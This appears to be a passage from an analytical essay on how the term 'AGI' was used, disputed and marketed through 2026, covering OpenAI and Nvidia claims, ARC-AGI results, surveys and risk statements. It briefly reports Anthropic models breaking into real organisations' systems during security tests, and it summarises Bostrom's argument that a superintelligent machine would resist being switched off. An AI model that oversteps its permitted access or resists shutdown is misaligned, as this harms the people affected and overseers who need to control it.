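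With this phrase, Microsoft could join the race publicly while promising to be safer than its competitors. But "humanist" describes how Suleyman wants the system to behave, and nobody knows how to guarantee that behavior in a system much more capable than its makers. The emphasis on particular problems also makes the goal easier to reach. A program that beat every doctor at diagnosis but could do nothing else would be narrow AI by DeepMind's standards, like the chess program Stockfish.

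OpenAI's own substitute was mostly a schedule. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reported that when Altman was asked during a livestream in late 2025 when AGI would happen, he said OpenAI hoped to have AI "research interns" in 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by 2028. This is more useful than any of the new names because it gives a job and a date, though people could still argue about what an intern must be able to do. Altman seemed not to mind which word people used. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he said OpenAI was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence", as if these were one goal.

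### Altman puts AGI in the past, then in the future

In December 2025 Altman suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that everyone agree that "AGI kinda went whooshing by". He said it had not changed the world much yet, "but okay, fine, we built AGIs", and regretted that "we never defined that". If "we" meant OpenAI, he was wrong, because the company had defined AGI in its charter and put the definition in a contract.

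He proposed to define superintelligence better than AGI had been defined. A system would qualify if it could do a better job as president of the United States, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory than any person could, even one using AI. This definition is concrete but hard to test, since no country is likely to let a machine be president. Morris and colleagues had raised the same difficulty about the charter's definition of AGI.

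Seven months later, in a July 2026 podcast, Altman again placed AGI in the future. He said that it was very near and that GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's newest model, was close to the threshold, according to 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. On 26 August, TIME published interviews with OpenAI's leaders in Heath (2026), *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*, Altman told TIME he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of the year. He also expected the coming Astra model to be the first to invent new things "in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing".

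On 1 September, six days after the TIME interviews appeared, Sources released the podcast *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*. In it, Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reported. He said declaring AGI would have no significance at all, though he still thought it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

The September and August statements are compatible, because a person can expect to pass a milestone and still think it doesn't matter. The December remark is harder to reconcile with the July one. Models improved between the two interviews, so a fixed definition that the earlier models had met could not still have been out of reach.

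### What Brockman said at the Astra launch

On 3 September, two days after Altman's podcast appeared, Greg Brockman briefed reporters on GPT-6 Astra. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he also said it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI. He thought people would look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model".

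Greg Brockman made his most direct statement in The Washington Post, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. He said he would "leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves" whether Astra qualified as AGI, then added, "I think we're there."

When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), citing the exchange from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that Brockman was treating AGI as the marketing term it had become. Brockman was careful to give a personal opinion and not a corporate finding. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) points out that OpenAI's official account on X listed benchmark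 results without using the word. Brockman's opinion had no legal effect, because the companies had removed the AGI clause in April and no regulator certifies AGI.

The fuss about Brockman's closing words obscured his reason for connecting Astra with AGI, which was that the model can operate a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Until then, engineers who wanted an AI system to use a company's software often had to write a separate connector for each program. Every program already has an interface for a general intelligence, its human user, so a model that can work through that interface can in principle use any program. Franzen reports that in the company's earliest days, OpenAI's researchers had discussed training such an agent.

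This is a good argument about breadth, but the launch results for reliability were less impressive. Astra scored 72.6% on part of the OSWorld test, only about seven points above GPT-5.6, though it took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that the results also omitted GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of economic work. GDPval compares a model's work with that of experienced professionals, and was probably the closest thing OpenAI had to a test of the charter's definition.

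Brockman told reporters that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but that it had come in bits and pieces. If he is right, any announcement date would be somewhat arbitrary. The phrase "AGI era" was convenient because it did not require an exact start date.

### Huang's post and the markets

Jensen Huang told Lex Fridman in March that AGI existed, though later in the same interview he put the chance that 100,000 AI agents could build Nvidia at zero. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" with Astra.

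Huang was replying to the chief executive of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe had built OpenAI's data centre there, and Nvidia had supplied the more than 100,000 chips used to train Astra. Huang added that another 400,000 were coming. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February. The Next Web observes that the strongest claim about Astra therefore came from a supplier and shareholder of OpenAI. On the day of Huang's reply, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution.

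According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus was right about the post, though Huang's conflict of interest doesn't make his claim false.

When American markets reopened on Tuesday after a holiday, CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, rose 15%, while SoftBank rose 2% and Nvidia fell 2% (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought investors were buying the companies most dependent on OpenAI because Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead. Investors would have had that reason to buy even if nobody had mentioned AGI.

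Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks that share prices are a poor test anyway and that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are a better one. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates:

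$$\Delta r\approx\Delta g$$

If investors believed some AI executives' forecasts of 10% growth, real interest rates would be near 10%. Rates had risen by three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of the rise to spending on data centres, but they were still far below that level and Astra barely moved them.

Roytburg also cites work by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. Halperin reads this as disappointment. It could also reflect fear, since he says investors worried about AI's dangers might buy Treasury bonds, which would lower yields.

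Low rates are relevant to whether Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, because machines that outperformed people at most economically valuable work should make the economy grow much faster, at least once companies put them to use. Low rates do not prove that Astra falls short of every definition, since a system could match an adult's mental abilities in tests and still take years to affect growth.

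### Had AGI arrived?

Some researchers thought AGI had arrived long before Astra. In their 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already general because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as an early general-purpose computer although it was slow, unreliable and hard to use. On this view, later models improved on existing AGI, as later computers improved on ENIAC.

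In people, language is a separate faculty, and some patients who lose it after brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. This raises the question of why mastering language should give a machine general intelligence. Musser reports Agüera y Arcas's reply that language models do not separate language from reasoning so cleanly, and that they can call on other programs where they are weak.

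A few academics have since reached the same conclusion. In February 2026 four professors at the University of California, San Diego, including the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, argued in Nature that existing models had human-level general intelligence. They wrote that a general intelligence need not be perfect or able to do everything, because no person is.

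Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, disagrees because current systems learn inefficiently. He told Musser that an intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet, or use vast computing power to answer the simplest question. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, while leading models train on trillions.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 answer part of this objection. Once trained, Astra could work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, so it can learn efficiently at least within a session. It still needed OpenAI's largest training run, but that matters only if the definition of AGI includes efficiency. Bach also goes beyond the human standard when he asks for a system that has "read far less than us" and reasons much better, since a machine could match a person without doing either.

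Astra needed a setup that kept its earlier reasoning available. That seems fair, since a person who forgot every thought between moves would also play badly. But the software around a model can greatly affect its score. According to Franzen, Nvidia had reported 100% on the test's public games in August, using an elaborate system of its own.

Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra saves time but lacks a creative spark. If he means that AI systems cannot produce anything new of value, his objection is out of date. AI systems have done mathematics that very few people could do, even with unlimited time. Fried reports that Astra helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, and within days of Astra's launch a stronger OpenAI model had produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

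Goertzel could reply that mathematicians had posed those problems, and that real originality means finding new questions or ideas that reorganise a field. Current systems have shown less of that, but most people never do it either, so it is too high a standard for AGI under nearly every definition in use.

When GPT-5 came out in 2025, Goertzel had listed three other things it lacked: real understanding, continuous learning and grounded experience. The lack of continuous learning remains the best reason to doubt that Astra is AGI, because people keep improving for months after they start a job, and Astra's notes are a limited substitute for that. His point about understanding does not conflict with definitions based on performance. His point about experience matters mainly to people who think AGI must handle the physical world.

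Roytburg presents a list of ten tasks by Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, as a way to make the standard of a well-educated adult concrete. One task is to master a new video game within hours, and Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that it can do something similar. Another is to write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which almost no well-educated adult can do. Forrester fairly complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. Critics of the laboratories had also let the standard for AGI rise.

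Halperin agreed that AGI had not arrived, and described asking a model to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours, whereas a human assistant could have done such a dull job alone. But Halperin had used GPT-5.6, so his experience is weak evidence about Astra, whose main improvement was in operating software.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, gave Information Age a different reason for doubting that Astra is AGI. She said no definition is stable enough to judge it against. But that is an equally good reason not to say that Astra falls short. Her questions about OpenAI's other definition, AI "generally smarter than humans", are more damaging. She asked which humans the definition means, what the AI must be smarter at, and which tools are allowed.

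### Why the vocabulary kept changing

Executives' claims about AGI only partly followed the models' results. OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024 with a table of benchmark scores and no talk of AGI, and Astra was far more capable. Brockman could not have welcomed reporters to the AGI era in 2019, when GPT-2 could barely summarise a news article. But Altman said nine months before Astra that OpenAI had built AGIs, and Huang announced AGI in March.

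Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the finances of the organisations trying to build it. Huang is their best example, since belief in AGI helps sell chips. The substitute terms also fit their argument, because each suited its company's products or reputation. Toby Walsh agreed with Altman that AGI was a marketing term, but told Information Age that OpenAI still needed to "achieve" it to keep raising money. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

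This explanation works less well for Altman. Two days before the launch, he called AGI an irrelevant marketing term, which he would be unlikely to do if he were planning a marketing campaign around it, and OpenAI kept the word out of its official posts. The contract with Microsoft may have discouraged OpenAI from formally declaring AGI before April 2026, but Altman still said on a podcast in December that the company had built AGIs.

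The term's vagueness explains how he could say so many different things about it without anyone being able to prove him wrong, but not why he said them when he did. Most plausibly, better models made the claim respectable, commercial interests influenced who made it most loudly, and the lack of an agreed definition made it nearly risk-free.

That lack was partly the speakers' choice. DeepMind had published a definition detailed enough to argue about, as had Hendrycks and colleagues, but Huang and Brockman used neither. OpenAI also had a definition in its charter and a benchmark of economically valuable work, so Brockman could have shown reporters how Astra compared against them.

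## How the word changed which research gets done

AI research may have come to centre on large general models because a few laboratories adopted AGI as their goal. Or the success of large language models may have changed both what researchers did and what they called it, in which case the word "AGI" spread as a result of the change in research.

The order of events can help separate these explanations. If the goal redirected research, laboratories should have made unusual choices for its sake before those choices had succeeded. If success redirected it, people should have changed course after seeing the results, whether or not they used the word. Another sign of the goal's influence would be research that follows from a particular definition of AGI and that nobody had a commercial reason to do.

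DeepMind committed to general methods in 2010, and OpenAI had adopted AGI as its aim by about 2017, years before either had a chatbot product. Meta announced its pursuit of general intelligence only in 2024, and Amazon's AGI group took over existing language-model work. So the goal seems to have influenced research at a few laboratories, whose results then influenced almost everyone else. Anthropic avoids the term and does much the same research as OpenAI, but its founders came from OpenAI, so it is not an independent comparison.

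Belsunces Gonçalves gives the promise of AGI a larger role. He argues that the promise makes a machine that does not exist seem real enough for investors and researchers to plan around, and that their plans then help to create the machine. This is plausible, but his evidence comes from documents and statements by AGI's promoters, which show what they wanted people to believe but reveal little about how researchers chose their projects.

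### The case against a "north star"

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think AGI is a bad goal for the field. In their 2025 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, they describe six "traps" that make it hard to choose research goals well. They argue that talk of AGI worsens all six traps, which already existed in AI research.

One problem is the illusion that everybody means the same thing by AGI. The paper does not recommend imposing a definition to fix this. Researchers also disagree about what "fairness" and "privacy" mean, and the paper treats such disagreements as useful evidence that people want different things from technology.

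Vague goals also encourage bad science. If researchers say a model shows "imagination" because it can link an object to a wider visual scene, no result can prove them wrong until they say what a lack of imagination would look like. Machine learning researchers also tend to try many things, find one that raises a score, and write it up as if they had set out to test it. A goal as loose as AGI makes this harder for readers to notice.

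Another trap is to treat a choice of values as a technical matter. Calling people healthy partly describes them and partly expresses approval of their condition, and so does calling them intelligent. Anyone who defines intelligence must therefore decide which abilities are worth having. Legg and Hutter's formula is one of the paper's examples, and the criticism is reasonable. The formula gives simpler environments more weight, but someone who mainly wanted machines to nurse the sick would choose different weights.

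*Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argues that how people define AGI influences what they build. DeepMind's levels of AGI, for example, leave out physical tasks, which could steer researchers away from robots. But language models would probably have pulled ahead under any definition, because text was plentiful and easy to collect, while robots have to learn by moving about.

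Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "goal lottery" for cases where a goal wins through luck or incentives instead of merit. Luck helped deep learning, because chips that could do many calculations at once happened to suit neural networks. As examples of incentives, they cite OpenAI's emphasis on economically valuable work and the race for top scores on popular tests. They also note that the field neglected neural networks for decades while companies invested heavily in expert systems. That history supports a plea for variety in research, but it is awkward to use against AGI, because in 2010 the people pursuing AGI were a neglected minority too.

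Developers who call a system general can put off deciding what it is for, and a hospital or an employer then has to find out whether it works for them. This is called "generality debt", after technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later.

The remaining trap is exclusion. Psychologists have studied intelligence for generations, but AI developers mostly define it for themselves, and the people their systems will affect have even less say. The paper's best-known example of the harm is image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas. That software was narrow AI, so exclusion evidently does a lot of harm even without AGI.

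The paper recommends that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once with computing power spread more evenly, and involve more people in choosing them. If the field insists on a single aim, it should be to support and benefit human beings. (This is even vaguer than AGI, so it sits badly with the first recommendation.)

Researchers could respond by keeping the goal and improving the definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that DeepMind's levels avoid some of the traps, and that they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids the rest. But they object to having one vision for the whole field, which they think is why people like AGI as a goal. They also doubt that any definition could rid the word of its cultural associations. Events have supported this doubt, since Brockman and Huang announced AGI in September 2026 without using any of the careful definitions available.

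The paper doesn't measure how much the word "AGI" worsens score-chasing and unfalsifiable claims. Both were common in research on narrow AI, and showing that the word adds much to either problem would require comparing papers that invoke AGI with similar papers that don't.

### Testing a system with no defined purpose

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system built for a specific application, but that "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety". The quotation is from the abstract of their 2024 paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces.

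Engineers who test a lift decide what load it must carry, test it under that load, and put up a notice telling people not to exceed it. A company that advertises a machine for every task has no comparable set of conditions to test. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises the paper as arguing that nobody can then design tests to determine what people should and should not use the system for. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

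Nobody can certify a general system as safe for everything, but testing can still be useful. A tester can pick one danger, such as a model helping someone make a poison, and measure how often it happens. The result applies only to that danger, under conditions like those of the test. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, which shows that test conditions can differ from what the testers expect.

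The difficulty comes from the system's generality and would be the same if its maker called it an office assistant. But the goal still matters. Narrowing a product's scope makes it safer to test but moves it further from AGI, so a company that wants AGI has a reason not to do it.

Gebru and Torres also make the broader argument that the push for AGI descends from twentieth-century eugenics by way of transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings with technology. They group transhumanism with six other ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label tells us anything about the people it describes. Gebru and Torres's point about testing doesn't depend on the answer, because the origin of the makers' ideas doesn't affect how hard it is to test a system with no defined scope.

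### What the distant goal paid for

Defenders of AGI as a goal can point to the research it produced. In 2020 a company that wanted better translation had little reason to build GPT-3, which cost far more to train than a specialised system and did worse on many tests. OpenAI built it because it wanted one program that could attempt anything. DeepMind spent years on Atari games that it could never sell. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI when OpenAI's best language model was still GPT-2. A field that rewarded only specific, checkable goals would probably have rejected all of this work, which led to the most capable AI systems anyone has built.

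That is good evidence that the goal changed what some laboratories did, but weaker evidence that large models would not have been built without it. A 2012 contest in labelling photographs had convinced the field that deep networks worked. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and nearly every language model since, to improve machine translation. Google was also training general-purpose language models by 2018, partly for its search engine, and once Kaplan's team had shown that prediction improved steadily with size, any rich company had a reason to build bigger ones. The pursuit of AGI probably brought large general models forward by some years, though nobody can say how many.

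Judging the goal's influence by the successful projects can also introduce survivorship bias. A survey counted 72 AGI projects in 2020, and many had founders with the same distant goal but far less success. GoodAI and Vicarious also had funding. The projects that succeeded combined the goal with deep learning and a great deal of computing power.

Even if these laboratories succeeded completely, that would not show that everyone should have shared their goal. A field can benefit when a few people make extravagant bets and the rest do something else, which is roughly what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mean by pluralism.

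### What AAAI's members wanted

The most direct evidence of what researchers thought of the goal comes from a report by AAAI (2025), the society whose 2009 panel had been so sceptical. Its president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, assembled 24 experienced researchers, including Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the earlier panel. The 2009 interim report had not used the term AGI, but the new report gave it one of 17 chapters. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) introduced a series of video discussions among the panel's members, which began with AGI.

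They also surveyed the society's community and received 475 replies. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 19% worked in corporate research, and 53% were in North America. The results below come from the report itself, from The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, and from a summary by O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

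| Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|
| Will scaling up current AI approaches produce AGI? | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| Which matters more, an acceptable balance of risks and benefits or the direct pursuit of AGI? | 77% the balance, 23% AGI |
| Should research pause until safety mechanisms are in place? | 70% opposed |
| Should the public control AGI that private companies develop? | 82% in favour |
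| How much of a system with human-level reasoning must use symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules? | 61.8% at least half |

Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, and slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, so the percentages for AGI may come from far fewer than 475 people. The question about priorities was also lopsided, because few people would reject an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and OpenAI would say that it wants AGI with that balance. It is more surprising that 23% still chose the direct pursuit of AGI.

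The forecast about scaling now looks wrong, at least under the looser definitions. By early 2025 "current approaches" already included models that learned by trial and error to reason in long chains of steps, and laboratories spent the next eighteen months scaling these up. One result was GPT-6 Astra, which plausibly meets DeepMind's standard for "Competent AGI". Under the stricter definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, the majority could still be right. According to The Decoder, the weaknesses the panel saw in existing systems included poor long-term planning and an inability to learn continuously. Models have since improved greatly at planning, but much less at continuous learning.

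In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues had run a larger survey on a different question, whether AGI was inevitable, without defining the term. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 replies, 77% of them from universities and research organisations. Of the respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest did neither. This is compatible with the AAAI result, since someone can expect AGI to arrive by a method other than scaling.

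Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were less likely than those who didn't to name hype as their main worry (2%, compared with 10%), and more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Enthusiasm about AI could easily produce both the belief and the wish for speed, so this doesn't show that believing in AGI makes people want to hurry.

Researchers' preferences had little influence on which research got done. Three-quarters of AAAI's respondents doubted that scaling would lead to AGI, and most ranked AGI second, but companies went on to spend unprecedented sums on scaling in pursuit of it. Most respondents to the larger survey agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities.

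### Researchers and computing power move to companies

Industry gained this role partly by hiring the researchers. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, published in Science in 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that the share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021.

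Researchers began moving to companies too early for the word "AGI" to have started the trend. In 2004, Goertzel's book was still awaiting publication, and the companies hiring AI researchers wanted better search results and advertisements. AAAI attributes the later moves to the hardware that companies have. A researcher who needs thousands of chips has few other places to go. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that even top research universities have a fraction of the computing power of many corporations, and that public schemes to share computers have not closed the gap.

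The goal of building AGI affected where some researchers worked and what they did there. Sutskever turned down much larger offers elsewhere to join OpenAI, and Zuckerberg adopted the goal partly to recruit researchers. The organisations most committed to AGI also came to be among those with the most computing power, so their goal influenced research far more than it would have if the field had voted on it.

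University researchers often had to study systems they could not have built. AAAI describes a shift in attention from properties engineers design into a system to "emergent" behaviours, which people discover only by testing it. That shift follows from the way large models work and would have happened even if their makers had never mentioned AGI.

### How alignment became a research field

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, probably owes more to the goal of AGI than any other part of AI research does. It began with the question of how to control machines at least as capable as people. Researchers could hardly work on that while their colleagues considered such machines a disreputable subject. AAAI says that AI researchers learned from the field's "winters" to avoid speculating about the future, and that philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did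 so instead.

The order of events is unusually clear here. In 2017, when language models could barely write a paragraph, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Shane Legg and Dario Amodei published a way to teach a program a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network then learned to give every clip a reward, $R$, that would predict their choices:

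$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}$$

If two clips have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If $A$'s reward is one point higher, its chance rises to about 73%. The robot practised whatever earned the highest predicted reward, and it learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices.

The backflips had no commercial value, but the researchers were interested in what AAAI calls the "King Midas problem", that a machine may follow its instructions exactly without doing what its makers meant. Five years later OpenAI used the same technique to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Research that began with concern about far more capable machines had become a standard part of making a commercial product. AAAI's report describes feedback from thousands of people as part of modern training.

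After 2022 the field grew more because of the models' success than because of the goal of AGI. Companies had to stop chatbots from insulting customers or explaining how to build weapons, and alignment methods helped. Academics also became less wary of the subject. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI drew 700 people to its first conference in February 2025, and 67.5% of those who answered AAAI's questions on ethics and safety called the topic relevant or very relevant to their own research. That figure includes work on privacy and misinformation, which doesn't depend on AGI.

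A commitment to AGI also did not guarantee resources for alignment research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team that would work out how to align superintelligence, but it disbanded the team in May 2024.

### ARC-AGI, a benchmark built on a definition

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that researchers should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than its skill at particular tasks. A program can become very good at a task through enormous amounts of practice, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. He published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

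The test's name became ARC-AGI in 2024, when Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a contest with large cash prizes. The puzzles had not changed, but they were now presented as a test of progress towards AGI rather than of abstraction, and they attracted much more attention. That December OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use far more computing power. Within three weeks ARC Prize was describing its new foundation as "a North Star for AGI".

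Chollet and his colleagues responded with harder tests. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced them with games that come without instructions. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all the games and the best AI systems scored below 1%.

| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | best contest entry, 2025 | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | best contest entry, 2026 | 91.25% |
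| ARC-AGI-3 | Anthropic's Opus 4.7, earlier in 2026 | 0.18% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup, September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | best contest entry, December 2026 | 72.56% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, special setup, December 2026 | 100% |

The contest results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Entrants must publish their code, and it must run offline, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of OpenAI's models.

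These rules make ARC the best example of a definition of AGI changing what researchers do. Nobody sells solutions to coloured-grid puzzles, but ARC Prize paid for them because it thought "new ideas" were still needed. Its top paper award for 2025, worth $50,000, went to *Less is More*, about a network with roughly 7 million parameters, when GPT-3 had 25,000 times as many. The prizes therefore drew some people away from scale, the approach that most companies pursuing AGI had chosen. Two groups working towards "AGI" could do nearly opposite kinds of research because they defined it differently.

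Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubted that this was worth the drawbacks. They expected ARC to become one more leaderboard, with journalists and marketers encouraging the race for the top score. This has happened to some extent. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement highlighted Astra's 99.9% rather than the 62.7% it scored with the standard setup.

The gap between those figures also has a less cynical explanation. OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was puzzled that GPT-5.6, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. The score tripled when OpenAI kept the model's earlier reasoning, which the standard setup discarded, and let the model condense its history when that history grew too long. GPT-5.6 then completed all six levels of one game in which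 no leading model had got past the first.

The low scores of early 2026 partly measured the software around the models, and anyone who used them to judge how far away AGI was would have been badly misled. Chollet, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote him, expects AGI to have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tests that are easy for people and impossible for AI, a criterion that doesn't depend on any one score.

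It is harder to tell whether ARC changed research at the large laboratories. OpenAI clearly studied its results on the test, but it had good reason to improve its models' memory and planning anyway, because an assistant needs both to be useful at work.

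## How the word changed the perception of risk

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Early researchers could discuss the dangers of intelligent machines because they could talk about building them. Once the field stopped talking about that goal, the dangers became harder to discuss too. Anyone who warned about AGI had to assume it was possible, and so was making the kind of forecast that had embarrassed the field.

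Goertzel and Kurzweil could promote thinking machines without dwelling on the risks, but anyone who wanted to discuss the risks had to defend the forecast that such machines would be built first. A warning also implied that colleagues might be doing harm. The 2009 AAAI panel dealt with the subject by suggesting that scientists reassure the public. The published version of *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) still described a split between people who worried about superintelligent machines and people who ignored the matter or considered it science fiction.

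### Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico meeting

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine able to improve its own design might quickly become far more capable than people. He also argued that great intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, even making paperclips. Whatever the machine's goal, he reasoned, it would probably find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, which might bring it into conflict with people. The argument did not depend on a date, so readers could take it seriously without accepting any forecast of when such a machine would be built.

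Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. Elon Musk recommended it and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bostrom mostly used the terms "superintelligence" and "human-level machine intelligence" rather than "AGI".

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought academics and people from industry to Puerto Rico for a meeting closed to journalists. The resulting open letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", so that systems do what people want. It did not mention AGI or extinction. DeepMind's three founders signed it, as did Yann LeCun and both chairs of the 2009 panel, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman. Musk then gave $10 million for research grants. The mild wording let people who feared extinction and people who thought the fear absurd sign the same letter, but it left open how serious the danger was. Andrew Ng made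 his remark about overpopulation on Mars two months later.

Bostrom's arguments and the signatures of respected researchers probably did more to make the subject easier to raise than the abilities of machines in 2015, none of which was close to AGI. DeepMind's success also helped, because it had made the people who talked about AGI harder to dismiss.

### Three public statements

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared on 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4. Its signatories asked laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, but no leading laboratory paused. The letter referred to "human-competitive intelligence" and used "artificial general intelligence" only when quoting OpenAI. The first 1,100 or so signatories included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve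 Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, according to Fortune (2023).

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center wrote in a preamble that it could be "difficult to voice concerns about some of advanced AI's most severe risks", which is good evidence that some of the taboo had survived until 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement. Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that LeCun, then at Meta, was missing.

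On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it "will be done safely and controllably". Most of the first signatories named in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) came from outside the industry, ranging from Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell to Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry and an adviser to the Pope. The three chief executives who had signed in 2023 were not among them.

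| Text | Main term | Signatories from leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico letter, January 2015 | AI | DeepMind's founders |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | human-competitive intelligence | no heads of the leading laboratories |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI | heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | superintelligence | no heads of the leading laboratories |

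None of these groups chose "AGI" as its main term, but the word helped them indirectly. Once companies had announced what they were trying to build, critics no longer had to argue that anyone was trying to build it. The pause letter quotes OpenAI on AGI, and the 2025 statement begins from the companies' "stated goal of building superintelligence".

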